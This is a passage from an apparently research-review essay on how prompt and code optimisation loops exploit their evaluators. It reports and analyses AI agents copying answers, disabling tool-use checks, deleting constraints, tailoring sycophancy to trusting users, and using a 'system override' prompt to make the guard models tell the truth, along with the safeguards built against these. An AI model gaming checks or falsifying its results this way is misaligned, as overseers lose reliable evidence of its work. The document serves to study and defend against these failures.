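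Wahi also counts copied answers as an optimiser failure, although the agents under test did the copying. In early runs, the agents could read the expected answers in their workspace. Agents that used them scored 100 per cent on a suite of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1 per cent in a clean run. They also scored 100 per cent on five other suites, where clean scores ranged from 35.3 to 88.9 per cent. These differences may overstate the effect of copying, because the agents also had no file tools in the clean runs. In one run without tools, four cases timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to read a reference file.

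### Attempts to improve the judge

The obvious way to fix a bad judge is to improve its prompt. Wahi reports six rounds of work on the code judge, including the baseline as the first.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches with the reference, out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with backend memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
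| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Only the last change clearly helped. A language model writes its output in order, so a judge that gives the score first can only justify it afterwards. Wahi reports a gain of 9.3 percentage points over the fifth round, but the gain over the original prompt is 5.6 points, or three directories. Repeat runs of an unchanged suite typically differed by at most one case, so a gain of three is probably more than noise, though this is one comparison with one family of models.

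Tuning the judge on a small subset gave a misleading result. The judge exactly matched the engineers' ratings on 80 per cent of the subset, but with the same prompt it matched only 51.9 per cent of the references on the full suite. Wahi gives the size of the subset as 15 directories in one place and ten in another. If the full suite includes the subset, the judge matched between 41 and 45 per cent of the remaining directories. Wahi lists this under reward hacking, but it looks more like chance inflated the subset score, and the switch from human to model-generated references may have widened the gap.

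A first-hand report from Dropbox is evidence against Wahi's conclusion that rewriting a judge's rubric soon stops helping. Dropbox's search product, Dash, uses a judge to rate from 1 to 5 how relevant a document is to a query. Wang and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, describe moving this judge from o3, an expensive OpenAI model, to the cheaper gpt-oss-120b and using GEPA to rewrite the prompt. The judge's average squared distance from human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 8.83 to 4.86. If 100 means being off by 4 points every time, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.9 points.

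Dropbox had advantages that Wahi's team lacked. Its original prompt was written for a different model, which left more room for improvement, and people had written an explanation for each rating. GEPA's proposer had access to those explanations and to the judge's own reasoning. But Wang and Meyerzon don't say whether they measured the improvement on held-out ratings, so the reported improvement may be too high. Together, the two reports suggest that rewriting a judge's prompt can work when the proposer has detailed human feedback.

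Dropbox's optimiser copied keywords, usernames and whole phrases from the training documents into prompts, which improved results on those documents but not on others. Some candidate prompts changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. The engineers added warnings to the feedback that the proposer reads, along with further constraints that kept the task fixed.

Wang and Meyerzon also scored unreadable output as fully incorrect, whereas Wahi's loop silently gave it a 3. Under their rule, the prompt with the missing rubric would have ranked last. The rule matters most for weak models. With the original prompt, the small model gemma-3-12b gave 358 unreadable responses out of 856, and its error was 46.88. After optimisation with MIPROv2, nine responses were unreadable and the error was 17.26. If each unreadable response counted as an error of 100, better formatting explains more than the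 whole improvement. The error on readable responses would have risen from about 9 to 16, perhaps because the newly readable ones were harder to rate. The new prompt still deserved the better score, since a program can't use a rating it can't read, but the combined score is weak evidence of whether the model became a better judge. Wang and Meyerzon decided that gemma-3-12b was too weak for their most important work.

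### Checks that a judge can't overrule

Wahi argues that a judge should advise the loop but not make the final decision. The team's later system, PROCTOR, separates the jobs of proposing, approving and applying a change.

1. A *Critic* reads the failed training cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not write prompt text.
2. An *Optimizer* reads the diagnosis and drafts a small edit. It has no tools and can't apply the edit.
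3. Mechanical checks reject an edit that adds more than one example or normally more than two instructions, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or changes the required output format.
4. A *Teacher*, which is another judge, reviews whether the edit is clear and general.
5. A coordinating agent applies the edit and reruns the suite. It undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

The Teacher can't approve an edit that fails a mechanical check. The order also saves money, because text checks cost almost nothing. In the one run with full accounting, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher used about 15,000 tokens in total, while running the 100-case suite used about 45 million.

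The last step is more lenient than greedy acceptance because it keeps an edit even if the pass rate stays the same. On a suite of nine cases, it could keep many useless edits.

The Teacher must judge whether a specific instruction is knowledge or memorisation, which no mechanical rule can settle. A contract-length limit taken from a published standard would still be correct if every test case changed, but the same limit inferred from three failing cases might not be, although the two instructions could be worded identically. The Teacher therefore has to judge where the instruction came from, and may get it wrong.

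PROCTOR also sets aside held-out cases where the suite is large enough. On the 100-case suite, one optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result in the work that supports a claim of generalisation. But the held-out gain is only two cases. If those were the only two results that changed, chance alone would produce the same gain one time in four, as with the shop's 20 messages. The same judges also scored the held-out cases, so those cases couldn't have exposed the vocabulary trick.

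### Cases that no honest system can pass

The most unusual safeguard began as a labeling mistake. The label for one contract case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No sensible analysis would produce that answer, so the agent failed the case whenever it did its own analysis. It passed in the runs where it could read the answers, which is how the team discovered that it was copying them.

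PROCTOR now plants such *canary cases* deliberately, and a perfect score triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result. A canary can reveal that answers leaked even if nobody knows how. It doesn't detect a biased judge or an ordinary wrong label, and an agent that copied only some of the answers could avoid it. Canaries should also be kept out of the cases that the Critic reads. Otherwise the loop may treat one as a failure to fix and add a rule about full stops, much as it deleted good rules because of the wrong tax label.

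### The 13 recorded interventions

Over roughly 50 iterations, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversions by the automatic checks.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| Edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many new examples | 2 |
| Placeholder in place of the rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed the canary case | 1 |

Wahi describes each as a corrupted or regressed change that the checks stopped, but the total overstates how well the checks worked. The placeholder prompt won in the early loop, and Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. When the canary exposed the copying, it was there by accident and was not yet a deliberate check. Both rejections for too many examples occurred because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three new examples while the check allowed one.

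That leaves nine interventions, and the six reversions are the most informative. The Teacher had approved all six edits, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent, so reading an edit was a poor substitute for testing it. The count excludes harmful edits that every check missed, so it can't be used to work out what share of harmful edits the safeguards catch.

Wahi says three failures have no mechanical solution. First, a judge can misjudge severity. In one case, it failed an agent that had correctly reported an illegal 36-month contract term, because the agent had not reported a stray semicolon. Second, a judge tends to reject correct explanations that differ from the reference. Third, the system's design lets the Optimizer revise a rejected edit up to three times and keep a record of the Teacher's objections, so it may learn to get the Teacher's approval without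 improving the edit.

### Restricting what the loop may change

Dropbox relied more on limiting what the optimiser could change. Several Dash processes depend on the o3 judge, so the engineers didn't let the optimiser rewrite the judge's prompt. People explained the judge's worst errors and turned the explanations into one-line rules, such as lowering the rating of most documents more than a year old. The optimiser could only choose which rules to include and how to combine them. It could still choose a bad combination, but it couldn't delete the rubric or write new rules.

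*How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes how the company then used judges to improve its chat agent. The engineers first tuned the judges to agree with human labels. GEPA then proposed prompts for the agent, and the judges scored each one on past internal chats. Most edits had to be small, and automatic checks covered the prompt's structure and size. After launch, incomplete answers fell by 26 per cent and answers that missed a key part of the request by 13 per cent.

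Jumani and Meyerzon don't say how they counted incomplete answers after launch. If the same judges did the counting, the result isn't independent evidence of quality. But the agent's responses became 9.8 per cent shorter on average, so the loop hadn't simply exploited a preference for long answers.

Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, tested another simple restriction, a limit on prompt length, on a classifier that checks conversations (Wang, 2026, *Optimizing GEPA for production*). With 500 examples instead of 50, GEPA's prompts grew 75 per cent longer and held-out performance fell by 2 per cent. Wang recommends a limit of 1,500 characters to prevent overfitting, but in Decagon's test the limit lowered performance by 0.8 per cent while making prompts about four times shorter. This result supports using the limit to save time and money, but not to make prompts generalise better.

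### Using real users as the evaluator

A loop can measure what users do instead of relying on judges. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used this approach to improve the prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each of eight cycles, agents analysed recent conversations and wrote new prompts. Clinical reviewers checked these candidates, so the loop had some human supervision. The company then tested one to three candidates on real users for about 48 hours. It excluded any that did worse on tests of safety or sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. From the rest, it adopted the one that most increased next-day retention, the share of users who return the following day.

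Seven cycles produced a new prompt, and multiplying their measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4 per cent. Only two of the gains were convincing on their own. Zhu and colleagues corrected for the winner's curse by pulling each gain towards the average of all candidates, which reduced the total to 13.2 per cent, so more than half of the original figure was probably luck. The average gain per new prompt fell from almost 4 per cent to just under 2. Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7 per cent over the same period, but the app was also changing in other ways, and Zhu and colleagues don't treat the rise as confirmation.

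The correction accounts only for chance. Retention is still a proxy for whether the chatbot helps, because people might return to one that flatters them or makes them dependent. Zhu and colleagues chose it because the company can record it automatically, whereas symptom questionnaires burden users, and many stop answering them. They cite a study of Ash in which people who used the chatbot more also improved more on a depression questionnaire. This doesn't show that a prompt that brings people back also makes them better, since people who are already improving may be more likely to keep using the app. Testing this would require comparing symptoms between users of the old and new prompts.

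## Reports of exploited evaluators in code search

Code-search loops score programs by running them, but this doesn't rule out reward hacking. Several research teams have described programs that earned high scores by skipping part of the task, and their descriptions are usually detailed enough to show which check was missing.

### Cache policies that discarded nothing

A language model stores intermediate results for every token of its prompt in a *KV (key-value) cache*, which it uses each time it writes a new token. With long prompts, the cache can take up as much memory as the model's weights. An *eviction policy* saves memory by choosing which tokens' entries to discard. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for better policies.

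Each candidate program had one function that scored the tokens and another that returned the indices (positions) of the tokens to keep. The evaluator compressed the cache accordingly, without counting the indices, and tested a model on RULER, a benchmark of 13 tasks such as finding facts in a long text.

Two runs in a set of four produced programs that scored 95.6 on the full benchmark while supposedly discarding 88 per cent of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with the whole cache. The researchers found the scores suspiciously close, so they checked which tokens the programs kept. The programs had kept all of them, although the limit for a prompt of 4,096 tokens was about 490.

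The cause was an edit by the proposer that dropped the five-character expression `[-k:]`. The original code arranged the indices so that the *k* best came last, then used this expression to take only those. Without it, the function returned the whole list.

With the expression restored, one program scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. An existing method, ChunkKV, scored 69.2, so neither program improved on it. Poudel and colleagues changed the evaluator so that a policy choosing individual tokens must return exactly the permitted number of indices, with no duplicates and none out of range. The evaluator now rejects any other output as invalid, however well the model performs with it.

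The other failure occurred in a 1,500-round run whose starting program placed the selection function outside the block marked for the proposer to edit. By round 1,073, the best program scored 90.7, about half a point below the researchers' own best policy. By round 1,264, a new program led with 95.6, again about the same score as with no compression. The proposer had rewritten the selection function, which was supposed to be locked, and removed the same five characters. The evaluator in this run also failed to check the number of indices, so the search replaced a genuine policy with one that did no compression.

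The markers gave no protection because OpenEvolve did not enforce them. Its standard request to the proposer did not mention them, and the code that applied the edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting edits outside the marked block, which would take about ten lines of code, and telling the proposer about the boundary. They conjecture that a stronger reasoning model would be more likely to stay within an unenforced boundary. They report the program from round 1,073 as the run's result and treat the later score as a measurement error.

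### Shortcuts in systems research

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, applied OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve to ten problems in computer systems. They describe exploits in four of them.

| Task | What the program did | What should have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread the specialised parts, or *experts*, of a large model evenly across processors | Gave zero weight to 97 per cent of the experts | A rule that every expert must have at least one copy |
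| Place models on processors at low cost | Deleted the memory limit, then caught the resulting error and carried on | A memory limit that the proposer could not edit |
| Send data cheaply between cloud services | Left out some of the data, cutting the apparent cost by 90 per cent | A check that all the data arrived |
| Improve a team of cooperating agents | Bypassed one stage of the evaluation | A requirement to complete every stage |

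For the first task, the researchers added the missing rule to the evaluator. The best program they then report balances the load about as well as a proprietary program and runs 13 times as fast. For the data-transfer task, the lowest average cost among the framework and model combinations they tested was 690, compared with 626 for the best human design, so the search achieved nothing close to the 90 per cent saving without exploiting the evaluator.

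The memory-limit and data-transfer exploits both arose when the proposer could rewrite the whole file. Cheng and colleagues observed that whole-file rewrites led to more exploits, and subtler ones, than edits to selected lines. A whole-file rewrite can alter the code that sets the constraints as well as the code the search is meant to improve. It also gives a reviewer more changes to read. The researchers give these two examples but no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

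Limited edits also protect less than they might seem to. The version of OpenEvolve that Poudel and colleagues used applied limited edits outside the marked block without raising an error, although Cheng and colleagues describe the memory limit as safe from such edits because it can sit outside the block. The cache exploit needed only a tiny edit, so capping the number of changed lines would not have stopped it. The software that applies the edits has to enforce the block's boundary, and the evaluator still has to check the output.

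Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with limited edits and allowing whole-file rewrites only when the search needs larger changes. They advise removing code that the search doesn't need from the file before allowing those rewrites. They also recommend evaluators that combine several measures and include tests designed to catch cheating.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies code search to a coding agent, a program through which a language model can read, write and run code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof.

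Their search began with one simple agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent examines the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent.

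When the record of earlier work grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as ordinary text without using any tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers ran a separate search to try to remove this fault from the agents.

For this search, Zhang and colleagues tested each agent on three tasks and scored it from 0 to 2. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding false claims of tool use. Once it made none, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every model call. To detect false claims, the checker searched the model's text for special markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever it used a tool. If it found any, it flagged the text as an imitated tool call.

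One agent earned a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Its model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer recognise them. A comment in the edit reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which looks like ordinary tidying, so the edit doesn't show that the model intended to defeat the check.

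The second-best agent scored 1.67 without this trick. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and then tried remedies such as deleting invented results from the model's output. Deleting a false result can stop later steps from relying on it, but it doesn't make the agent run the missing test, so Zhang and colleagues credit this agent with only a partial solution. Picking the agent with the highest score would still have been wrong, because that agent had disabled the check.

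The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents because they had found that exploits were more common when the agents could see them. Hiding them wasn't enough, because the check depended on markers that the agent's own code produced. Separate software that records each tool call, outside the agent's control, would close this gap.

### Loopholes in mathematical checks

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found flaws in an evaluator instead of genuine solutions.

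One problem arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator tested it only at certain points. Suppose a curve must never fall below zero, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The curve *x*(*x* − 0.1) passes every check because it is zero at the first two points and positive at the rest, but it is negative between 0 and 0.1. If breaking the condition improves the score, a search will tend to find curves that break it between the test points. A finer grid makes the possible violations smaller but does not rule them out.

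A copy of Tao's blog post about the project, *math discovery at scale*, describes two more kinds of exploit. Some programs used degenerate solutions, extreme cases that satisfy the code without solving the intended problem. Others exploited scoring that was too lenient toward approximate answers.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes another AlphaEvolve project, a search for a formula to measure progress in a step-by-step geometric procedure. In the first few runs, some formulas used information that the evolved program should never have received: a count of the objects the procedure had created so far. That count keeps changing as the procedure runs, whether or not the geometry is becoming simpler. The researchers then limited the evolved function to a fixed list of numerical features, which reduced the opportunities to cheat.

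Two experiments in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* used language models as part of the evaluator. In the first, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program could pay to see the function's value at a point, or pay more to ask a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function and was told not to reveal it. The researchers tested each program on about 100 hidden functions to avoid rewarding programs that happened to suit only a few. This required hundreds of model calls per program, so they used a very cheap model as the oracle.

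At first the programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs used wordings that made the oracle name the function in its reply, and the best-scoring programs were those that extracted the name fastest. Testing on 100 functions guarded against luck, but the same trick worked across them. The researchers then allowed the oracle to answer only "yes" or "no" and converted any other reply to "yes". This stopped the leak, but the cheap model still gave many wrong answers. The resulting programs beat versions without access to language models but were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

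The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards, one of whom always lies, and three doors hiding different prizes. The best prize was $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won it every time, but it averaged only $83 because the cheap models playing the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions. Simpler wording raised the average to $94. The proposer's notes then included a plan to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". The final program told the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth, and it won $110 every time.

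The evaluator therefore marked down a correct solution and gave full marks to one that would fail in the puzzle as stated, where the liar keeps lying even when asked to stop. This case also differs from the missing characters in the cache policy because there was a written plan. The missing characters could have been an accidental edit that the search kept because it scored well.

An evaluator can also leave part of a task untested, even when no one is trying to exploit it. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the researchers told AlphaEvolve to find a method that worked for grids of every size, but scored it only on perfect-square sizes, so the instruction had no effect on which programs were kept. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tilings for those sizes, but one program that did so performed inconsistently on others.

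### Results that passed stricter checks

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of the 67 problems, matched it on 36, and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert in the relevant field might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team, which lacked expertise in many of the fields, took a day or two.

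Some of these results were checked exhaustively. In the ring loading problem, AlphaEvolve found two lists of 15 numbers that raised a lower bound from 1.1 to 1.119. The evaluator confirms a score by trying all 32,768 possible assignments, so there are no untested cases to exploit. An earlier researcher had described finding the previous record as cumbersome, while setting up AlphaEvolve took hours.

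The *moving sofa problem* needed a more careful evaluator. The problem asks for the largest rigid shape that can pass around a corner in a corridor, and the researchers studied a three-dimensional version with two turns. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the evaluator removed every part of the shape that would leave the corridor. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of these cuts, so the researchers instead represented the shape as a cloud of points, moved it in very small steps, and counted only the cells they could prove always stayed inside the corridor. This method can underestimate the volume but can't overestimate it. It gave AlphaEvolve's shape a volume of at least 1.81, compared with estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier designs.

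The researchers wanted small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a complete line in every direction, in grids whose coordinates wrap around after a prime number *p*. The evaluator could measure a construction for many primes, but checking examples cannot prove a formula for infinitely many primes. Google's Deep Think system therefore wrote a formula for the size and a proof, and the researchers compared the formula with the measured sizes. In one case they also used AlphaProof, another Google system, to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. AlphaProof could not handle the proofs for four and five dimensions, so people checked them by hand. One of the new three-dimensional constructions needs at most 697 of the 2,197 points when *p* is 13, and it refines the smaller terms of an earlier bound.

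A more recent project completely separates the search from the final check. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) concerns the number that describes how quickly the work of multiplying large matrices must grow. AlphaEvolve improved a program that computes an upper bound on this number using ordinary computer arithmetic, which introduces small rounding errors. A separate program then converts the solution to exact fractions and recalculates everything, rounding any approximated logarithm in the direction that cannot make the bound look better than it is. An evolved program that exploited rounding errors could score best in the search, but a false bound would not pass this check.

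### How the exploits came to light

In the cases with a clear account of the discovery, people first noticed the problem. Poudel and colleagues noticed an implausible score and then used a program to examine the tokens. Zhang and colleagues traced a perfect score to a particular edit. Cheng and colleagues don't say which method led to each discovery, but they could readily understand the generated programs in all their case studies, which probably helped. The exact recalculation and the Lean proof are second programs that could have caught an error, but the results they checked were sound.

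In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose researchers also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searched for faster code for Nvidia's processors. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for some operations. Because it had published the code as well as the scores, outside engineers were able to run the programs, and they found that at least one supposedly much faster program was slower than the original. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator, which let some programs avoid the correctness check. The company strengthened the evaluator and withdrew the affected claims for revision.

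The exploits that people noticed tended to produce extraordinary scores, such as almost no loss from discarding 88 per cent of a cache. An exploit that raised the score only modestly would be harder to spot. For example, a cache policy that kept 20 per cent of the tokens when the limit was 12 per cent would probably gain some accuracy and look like a better policy. Published accounts can't include exploits that nobody detected, and researchers may leave out those they fixed quickly.

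AlphaEvolve's 23 improvements don't show how often exploits occur either, because a list of search outcomes omits the false solutions that arose along the way. Two failures in four cache runs don't give a general rate, since all four used an evaluator with the same gap. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to choose a set of searches in advance and inspect the winning program from each, including those with unremarkable scores.

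## Tests of automatic checks and human review

The exploits reported in code search don't show how often a reviewer or an automatic check would catch an exploit with an ordinary score. A few experiments test reviewers more directly, but most of those reviewers are language models.

### Exploits stated in the prompt

A loop that edits only a prompt has to put whatever it learns into words. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (updated June 2026), Biddulph and Carroll tested whether this makes exploits easier to find. They compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which stores what a model learns in its weights, in three settings where the reward was designed to favour bad behaviour.

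| Setting | Task | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | Multiple-choice questions, half of them with a hint that points to a wrong answer | Following the hint earns the reward |
| Targeted sycophancy | Replies to simulated users with false or speculative beliefs | Agreeing earns the reward if the user has a history of trusting AI advice uncritically |
| Word chain | Chains such as "rock, roll, dice", where neighbouring words share a phrase, plus a critique of each link | The judge reads the critique, so admitting a weak link can cost points |

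Biddulph and Carroll checked whether GEPA's final prompt described the exploit, and whether models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before answering. Prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit in a significant majority of cases. In all three settings, trained models that exploited the reward at similar rates mentioned it less consistently.

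Under one sycophancy prompt, the generator was to look through its record of past conversations and decide whether the user was a "Skeptic", who checks advice with professionals, or a "Believer", who acts on it without review. It was then to tell Skeptics that their suspicions had no scientific basis and tell Believers that theirs were true, with jargon about quantum effects and surveillance. The trained models' reasoning sometimes included statements that they didn't believe the user's claims, but very rarely any mention of treating trusting users differently.

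This comparison favours prompts because Biddulph and Carroll picked tasks where a model can exploit the reward without planning it in writing. They note that exploits in coding tasks usually show up in the chain of thought, because they take planning. Prompts are still more practical to review, since a reviewer can read one document instead of the reasoning behind thousands of answers.

### Removing the exploit

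The researchers then had a language model delete only the parts of each prompt that described the exploit, a step they call *sanitisation*. The reward that GEPA had been optimising generally fell, the intended reward rose, and exploitation became less frequent. The cleaned prompts kept the gains from legitimate advice, such as how to find the best answer. In the sycophancy example, the cleaned prompt instructed the generator to point out the lack of scientific evidence and recommend professional help, whoever the user was.

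Biddulph and Carroll think a person could do this job, since each search produces only one prompt to inspect, but nobody did it in their experiments. They also cleaned the prompts after the search finished. If a loop continued from a cleaned prompt with the same flawed reward, it could find the exploit again.

In a few cases, the cleaning model deleted the main description of an exploit but left text that still encouraged it, so exploitation fell but did not stop. One leftover was a list of words for the generator to use, including "Quantum" and "RFID", which tended to make it endorse users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Another, in a prompt for questions whose hint was a fake grading script, described the generator as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the script's answer more often. Worked examples of the bad behaviour can also encourage it, even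 if the prompt never explains them.

The generator may also use an exploit that its prompt doesn't mention. In an early version of the word-chain task, the instructions asked for a ruthlessly critical assessment of each phrase, but the generator often wrote no criticism, even before optimisation. GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to hide flaws, so a reviewer comparing the old and new prompts would have found nothing wrong. The researchers changed the task to demand as many objections as possible to each phrase, which made the generator less likely to leave out criticism unprompted.

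In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, in which case a readable prompt reveals only the exploits that can be described. Showing GEPA examples of answers from a trained model narrowed the gap in reward.

However, restricting a loop to prompts doesn't ensure that it will find fewer exploits than reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compared how many of the known loopholes in sets of regulations different methods could find. In historical regulations, EvoPrompt found 53 per cent and reinforcement learning found 61 per cent. In fictional ones, EvoPrompt found 59 per cent and reinforcement learning found 52 per cent.

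These results concern the final prompt, but Liu, Xia and colleagues argue in *Reflection in the Dark* that the path GEPA takes to it is uninterpretable, because the rewrites aren't labelled with the problems they are meant to fix. In one of their tests, GEPA started from a defective prompt for grade-school mathematics and lowered accuracy from 23.8 to 13.5 per cent. Their own system writes down a hypothesis about what is going wrong before it rewrites the prompt. Such a record would help a reviewer. In Wahi's vocabulary case, for example, a reviewer could easily have mistaken the fixed passage that satisfied the judge for house style. The flaws that Biddulph and Carroll planted were much easier to recognise once somebody had written them down.

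### An agent that inspects evolved programs

A program can hide an exploit in a few characters, so reading it takes more work than reading a prompt. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a code-search loop in which coding agents write the candidate programs. After a program passes the evaluator, a separate agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Vesper does not let a flagged program become a parent of new candidates.

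The test problem was to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve's published sum is 2.6358. Each run had a budget of 40 million tokens, and the inspector was always gpt-5.1-codex-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. In the table, program counts are averages over two runs, and the best score is the highest valid one from either run.

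| Model writing the programs | Agents could look up past attempts | Inspector | Programs | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | Off | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | On | 338 | 26 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | Off | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | On | 568 | 92 | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | Off | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | On | 101 | 0 | 2.62721 |
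| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | Off | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | On | 87 | 0 | 2.61232 |

With the stronger model and no inspector, the highest recorded scores were above 10 billion. These scores can't be genuine, because 26 circles that fit in the square have a total area of at most 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 from the runs without an inspector.

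Judged by the best valid score, this crude filter matched the inspector in one comparison and beat it in the other three, although the paper credits inspection with better results for the stronger model. In the runs without an inspector, programs with impossible scores could become parents, yet those searches reached 2.63599. With only two runs per setting, small differences in the best score mean little, but there is no sign that the inspector helped the search.

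The filter works only because simple geometry sets a maximum score. The cache policies that discarded nothing scored about the same as an uncompressed model, so a maximum score would not have exposed them. An inspector should be most useful for catching exploits like these, but the circle problem doesn't test whether it can.

Inspection used part of the budget. Tokens per program rose by about 30 per cent with the stronger model, from 89,600 to 118,800 when agents couldn't look up past attempts, so the search tried a quarter fewer programs. Inspection's share of the cost in dollars was probably smaller. If the inspector accounted for the whole increase, it used about 10 million tokens per run, which would cost roughly 10 dollars at the cheap model's price, out of the paper's total of 391 dollars.

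Ishibashi and colleagues give no error rate for the inspector. It flagged none of the roughly 376 programs that the cheaper model wrote in the inspected runs, so it doesn't often reject legitimate programs by that model. It also let no impossible score through. But it may have missed exploits with believable scores, and some of the programs it flagged may have been sound.

They conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. The stronger model did so here, but access to the evaluation code mattered too. The same gpt-5.2-codex wrote about 1,500 programs under OpenEvolve, which asks for code in single requests, and none received an impossible score. Vesper's agents could open and edit files in a copy of the project that included the evaluation code. A fixed evaluator that the agents could not open or edit, and that checked all 325 pairs of circles for overlap, should have removed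 most of the need for an inspector.

### Held-out tests, judges and file checks

Measuring a check's errors requires comparing its verdicts with more reliable ones. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, used human review for that comparison. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and made cheating easy by putting the tests and the script that ran them in each agent's working folder, where the agent could read or edit both. Each agent solved each problem once, so the study doesn't involve a loop, but a loop that writes code could use the same checks.

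The researchers counted a program as reward hacking if it stored answers to particular tests or if the agent tampered with the testing. They put *heuristic* solutions in a separate category. An example is a program that works out small cases properly and returns 0 for every large one because 0 is usually right. They compared three checks:

- *Held-out tests*: up to ten tests per problem that the agent never saw.
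- *File-edit detection*: an alert whenever the agent changed or deleted a test file.
- *A judge*: a model that read the problem and the final program and classified the approach.

The main comparison covered Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's breakdown lists 14 hacks in 462 submissions. Seven passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, four passed every test, and three failed the visible tests. A loop would seldom keep a program that failed the visible tests, so the more relevant result is that held-out tests exposed seven of the 11 hacks that passed them. Of the four hacks that passed every test, three were on problems with defective tests. In the fourth, the Gemini agent edited the testing script but submitted a correct program.

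Held-out tests also failed four legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. These are false alarms for someone counting hacks, but a loop would be right to reject the programs because they didn't solve the problem. A more serious weakness is that three of Claude's heuristic programs passed both sets of tests. The tests for those problems covered the possible inputs poorly, and the held-out tests had the same gaps because they came from the same collection.

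File-edit detection contributed little. It flagged six Gemini runs, five that deleted the testing script and one that modified it, and all six programs were correct. It can't detect a program with stored answers, because such a program leaves the test files untouched.

The judges did better. The table lists their errors on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude, 12 of which the researchers count as hacks. A problem is ambiguous if its tests reject some valid answers or contain a mistake.

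| Judge | False alarms, clear problems | Missed hacks, clear problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Missed hacks, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
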